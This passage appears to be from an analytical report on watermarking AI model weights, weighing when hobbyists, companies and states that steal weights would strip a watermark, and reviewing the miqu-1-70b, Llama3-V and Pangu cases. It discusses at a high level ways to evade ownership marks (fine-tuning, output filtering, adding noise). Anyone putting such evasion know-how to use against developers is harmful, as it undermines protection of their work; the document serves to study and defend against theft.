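The watermark doesn't stop any of the three attackers from using the copied model. The hobbyist uses the open model and would have chosen it even without the watermark, the company removes the watermark, and the state runs the copy with the watermark intact.

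### The hobbyist

Running this model takes 16 H100s, which cost $32 an hour to rent at $2 per chip. A hobbyist who valued 100 hours of use a year at $4,000 would pay $3,200 in rent and come out $800 ahead. A hosted open model might be worth only $3,500 to the hobbyist but cost $100, because many customers share the hardware, leaving a gain of $3,400. The hobbyist can't share the cost of running the stolen model without telling other people about it.

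Stripping the mark is even less affordable. Fine-tuning all 671 billion weights, at 16 bytes each, takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, which requires 135 H100s. They would cost $270 an hour, so an OC1 budget would last less than four hours.

A hobbyist does have a reason to steal a smaller model if it runs cheaply and is better than any open one. But nobody is likely to catch a hobbyist who runs it at home, so there is still no reason to remove the watermark.

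The mark matters if the hobbyist publishes the copy, probably for attention rather than money. Suppose someone who works for one of the developer's partners values that attention at $5,000 and would lose a $50,000 job if identified. A separate mark in each partner's copy deters this person if they think it has more than a 10% chance of exposing them.

However, the mark identifies the leaked copy, not the person who leaked it. If an outsider steals a partner's copy and publishes it, the mark points to the partner. Someone who only reposts a leaked copy has even less to fear from it. Marks therefore mainly deter the people who were given copies, and give partners a reason to guard their copies.

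### The commercial thief and the courts

A company that sells access to a stolen model has to let strangers query it, and one of them may be the model's owner. In the table, running the marked copy carries an expected loss of $240 million, far more than the $50 million the company saves by using the stolen model instead of an open one. Stripping the mark costs $20 million in money and lost quality, and the remaining risk of getting caught adds another $20 million. The total is $40 million, so a company that strips the mark is still $10 million better off than if it used the open model.

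The threat of detection stops the company from using the marked copy but also gives it a reason to strip the mark. Changing only the loss if caught shows how much the company's choice depends on the courts. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Loss if caught | Run the marked copy | Strip it first | Use the open model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 288 | 279 | 250 | Run the marked copy |
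| 100 | 240 | 275 | 250 | Strip |
| 400 | 60 | 260 | 250 | Strip |
| 700 | −120 | 245 | 250 | Use the open model |

If the penalty is below about $36 million, the company uses the stolen model without removing the watermark. Between $36 million and $600 million, it removes the watermark and still uses the model, and above $600 million it abandons the model.

The loss from being caught depends on where the company keeps its money, staff, servers and customers. If all of them are in a country that won't enforce the owner's claim, the loss might be $20 million in foreign business. A company that earns $100 million abroad could lose it all, even if its home market is safe. One based in the owner's country could also lose the model and pay damages. RAND lists "legal cover" among the resources available to state-backed groups at OC4 and OC5. A company with that cover would have little to fear from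 a lawsuit at home, even if it stole the model with OC3 resources.

An attacker's location can also affect the chance of getting caught. A model's owner may never learn of a service that accepts only local customers, and may struggle to open an account to check it for the watermark.

A developer has little influence over foreign courts, but it can make the watermark harder to strip. If the loss is $400 million, raising the removal cost by $10 million would make stripping no better than using the open model. If the removal cost stays at $5 million, the loss would have to rise by $200 million instead, because a stripped copy carries only a 5% risk of incurring it.

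The company might also filter the model's answers instead of changing its weights. At the earlier price of $17 million, including lost quality, filtering is a better choice than stripping the watermark if the remaining chance of getting caught is below about 6%. Nasery and colleagues designed their evasion tests around this kind of thief.

### The state

A state can run the model on its own machines for its own staff, where the owner can't query it. The 2% in the table is the chance that a defector, a spy or a second leak exposes the copy. Stripping the mark would cost $55 million and halve that risk, a reduction worth $1 million. Even if removal were free and lowered the model's value by only 1%, the state would lose $10 million to gain that $1 million benefit.

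States may also pay less than $5 million for removal. RAND points out that a state's next attack costs much less than its total investment suggests, because the state already has the teams and tools. The same would apply to removal if the state had practised on other models. In this example the saving makes no difference, because most of the cost comes from lost quality.

A state doesn't fear a court, but it may want to protect the source that gave it the model. If the mark showed which copy had leaked, the developer might find the spy or close the hole in its network. Suppose the state passes the model to companies that sell access abroad, which raises the chance of discovery to 60%, and stripping the mark lowers it to 5%. If the state values its source at $100 million, stripping saves $55 million in expected losses, exactly what it costs. A state that valued its source slightly more would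 strip the mark before sharing the model.

### Tracing which copy leaked

If a state steals a model and runs it in private, a watermark is mainly useful for tracing the leak. If each copy has its own identifier, the developer can use the one in a recovered copy to tell which partner, server or backup to investigate. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, so narrowing the search could be valuable even when nobody can punish the state.

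Tracing requires a stricter detection threshold than claiming ownership. If the developer has issued 1,000 copies and each wrong identifier has a one in 1,000 chance of matching, there is about a 63% chance that at least one wrong identifier matches. To keep the overall risk near one in 1,000, the chance of a false match in each comparison must be about one in a million.

A long message can meet that requirement. With random 256-bit identifiers, requiring about 154 matching bits keeps the risk of a chance match below one in 1,000, and requiring about 167 keeps it below one in a million. A mark used to trace among 1,000 copies can therefore survive 89 damaged bits out of 256 instead of 102, which makes a thief's work slightly easier.

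The bigger limitation is that the identifier can trace stolen weights only to a particular copy, and good security usually means keeping the weights in a few closely guarded places. If all employees use the model on one server, the identifier shows only that the weights came from that server. Issuing more copies would make tracing more precise, but it would also give a thief more places to steal from. RAND puts the chance that a standard state operation can exploit additional, less secure copies at over 80%.

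The developer still has to obtain the stolen weights or be able to query them. It may not know to look, since most long-running intrusions by capable attackers go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. By then, the eight months of protection in the earlier example would be over, though tracing could still help close the leak.

A state might avoid the mark altogether by stealing the developer's methods too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a theft could save an adversary years of research. With the methods and enough chips, the state could train its own unmarked model, so it would gain less from the stolen weights.

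### One stripped copy can serve everyone

So far we have assumed that each thief pays to remove the watermark. If one of them removes it and publishes the resulting model, the removal cost R falls to zero for everyone else, though they still have to accept the quality lost in removal.

If removal cost $100 million instead of $5 million, the company in the table wouldn't pay that to save $50 million. But if somebody published a stripped copy, the company could use it and, after subtracting $15 million for lost quality and $20 million for remaining risk, still be $15 million better off than with the open model. This gain could shrink quickly, because every competitor could download the same copy.

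Publishing a removal method helps later thieves less than publishing the weights, because they still have to pay for compute and data. However, they may be able to use the method on the developer's other models.

Thieves who can afford expensive removal often have reasons not to publish the model. A company would be giving its product to competitors, and a state would lose its exclusive access. A state might still publish to hurt the developer, a kind of motive that Schechter and Smith's model of profit-seeking thieves leaves out. Hobbyists are more willing to publish but usually can't afford removal.

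That separation disappears when a mark is cheap to strip. In the earlier example with 70 billion weights, one removal run cost $29 in computing, so an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for 34 runs. A hobbyist with a published recipe could then carry out a removal that previously took a company or a state.

Thieves could also share the cost. If ten companies each paid $10 million toward the $100 million removal, each would gain $5 million before competition reduced it. But each would rather let the others pay, and every extra member might expose the group. If joining raised a company's risk of getting caught by just 1.25 percentage points, that would cancel its $5 million gain.

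Removing a watermark has to cost too much for anyone who might publish a stripped copy, including people who get the weights from someone else's leak, so a developer shouldn't judge the watermark only by the thief it expects to face.

### The leak of miqu-1-70b

Known cases give only partial evidence about these three attackers, because people usually discover a copied model through its publication. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The best documented leak of a marked model came from a customer's employee.

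In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link on 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the model's prompt format matched that of the French developer Mistral. Some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model".

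The public evidence of the model's origin was a prompt format, a suggestive name and then Mistral's confirmation. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer, so the case doesn't show that tracing worked. Mistral could have found the source another way, for example if it had given that version to only a few customers.

There is no public sign that anyone tried to remove the mark. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, one user asked whether quantizing the model had avoided the watermark. But according to Mensch, the watermarked version was already quantized. Others converted the weights back to a 16-bit format and reposted them. One user pointed out that this doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding, and nobody has reported whether the mark survived the conversion.

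The users had little reason to remove the mark. Mensch suggested on the page that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand that the model be taken down. The model was still available when VentureBeat published its report. With L close to zero, the rule predicts that people will run the marked copy.

The stolen model also performed well. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early tests put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most comparisons. One user in the Hugging Face discussion claimed to run it on a server that cost $30 a month. The claim is unverified, but it illustrates how one person's leak can give hobbyists a useful model for almost no money.

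### Copies of open models

Other recent disputes involve models that anyone could download. These cases are closer to plagiarism than theft, but they show what evidence people use to argue about a model's origin.

In 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that reads images and text. Within days, users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure, and Llama3-V's weights ran on MiniCPM's code after someone renamed the parameters, according to a Hugging Face discussion that accuses the Llama3-V team of stealing MiniCPM's work.

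The strongest evidence came from a feature that MiniCPM's developers hadn't announced. They had trained the model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using recently scanned images that they hadn't published. On 1,000 such images, MiniCPM and Llama3-V gave the same answer 87% of the time, while no other pair of models tested agreed on any. MiniCPM made 236 errors and Llama3-V made 194, of which 182 overlapped.

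This feature worked like a secret black-box test of ownership, although the developers hadn't designed it for that purpose. Someone copying the model couldn't have filtered out questions about an ability they didn't know it had. An owner who announces its watermarks to deter thieves gives up some of that secrecy.

Someone may have tried to disguise the copy. MiniCPM's developers suggested, with a question mark, that Llama3-V looked "somewhat similar to a noised version" of their model. When they added noise to MiniCPM's weights, the result behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V on the bamboo images. If someone did add noise to hide the model's origin, the attempt took very little compute and failed. The case offers little evidence about deliberate watermarks, because MiniCPM's developers didn't report putting one in the model.

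The two students apologised and acknowledged that their architecture was "very similar" (Peng, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). The model's page disappeared. ModelBest's chief scientist responded mildly, saying that it would be "a great virtue" if they made amends (TechNode, *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024). Public exposure may be a serious loss for people who publish a model to win recognition, even without a lawsuit.

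A dispute in July 2025 had a less certain outcome. A group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) say that Huawei reused the smaller model's weights and trained them further, and that such training isn't enough to hide a model's origin. zhangxinyue (2025) reports the two main pieces of evidence: a 0.927 correlation between patterns in the models' attention weights, and a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

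Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

Neither piece of evidence settles the matter. A copyright notice can show that Huawei reused some open-source code, but not that it reused the weights. A high correlation is persuasive only if independently trained models very rarely score as high, so the claim needs a tested false-positive rate, just as a watermark does. Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei could have trained the model further to improve it rather than to hide where it came from.

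The origin of Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor released in March 2026, is much clearer. Users spotted references to Kimi, Moonshot AI's line of open models, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Dataconomy reports that one of Cursor's founders called the failure to mention Kimi in the announcement "a miss". No theft took place, and there is no sign that anyone tried to remove a watermark.

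Composer 2 is still relevant to the cost of removal because of how much training Cursor added. A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as the base. That is far more than in any of the removal tests on language models. The training was worth the cost to Cursor because it made the model better at programming.

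A commercial thief might do the same with stolen weights. If that training erased the mark, the thief would have paid nothing extra for its removal, and R would be close to zero even though the training cost more than the original model. Nobody has reported whether a watermark would have survived Cursor's training, since the references to Kimi revealed the model's origin first. A developer worried about this kind of thief should therefore count only the work the thief wouldn't have done anyway.
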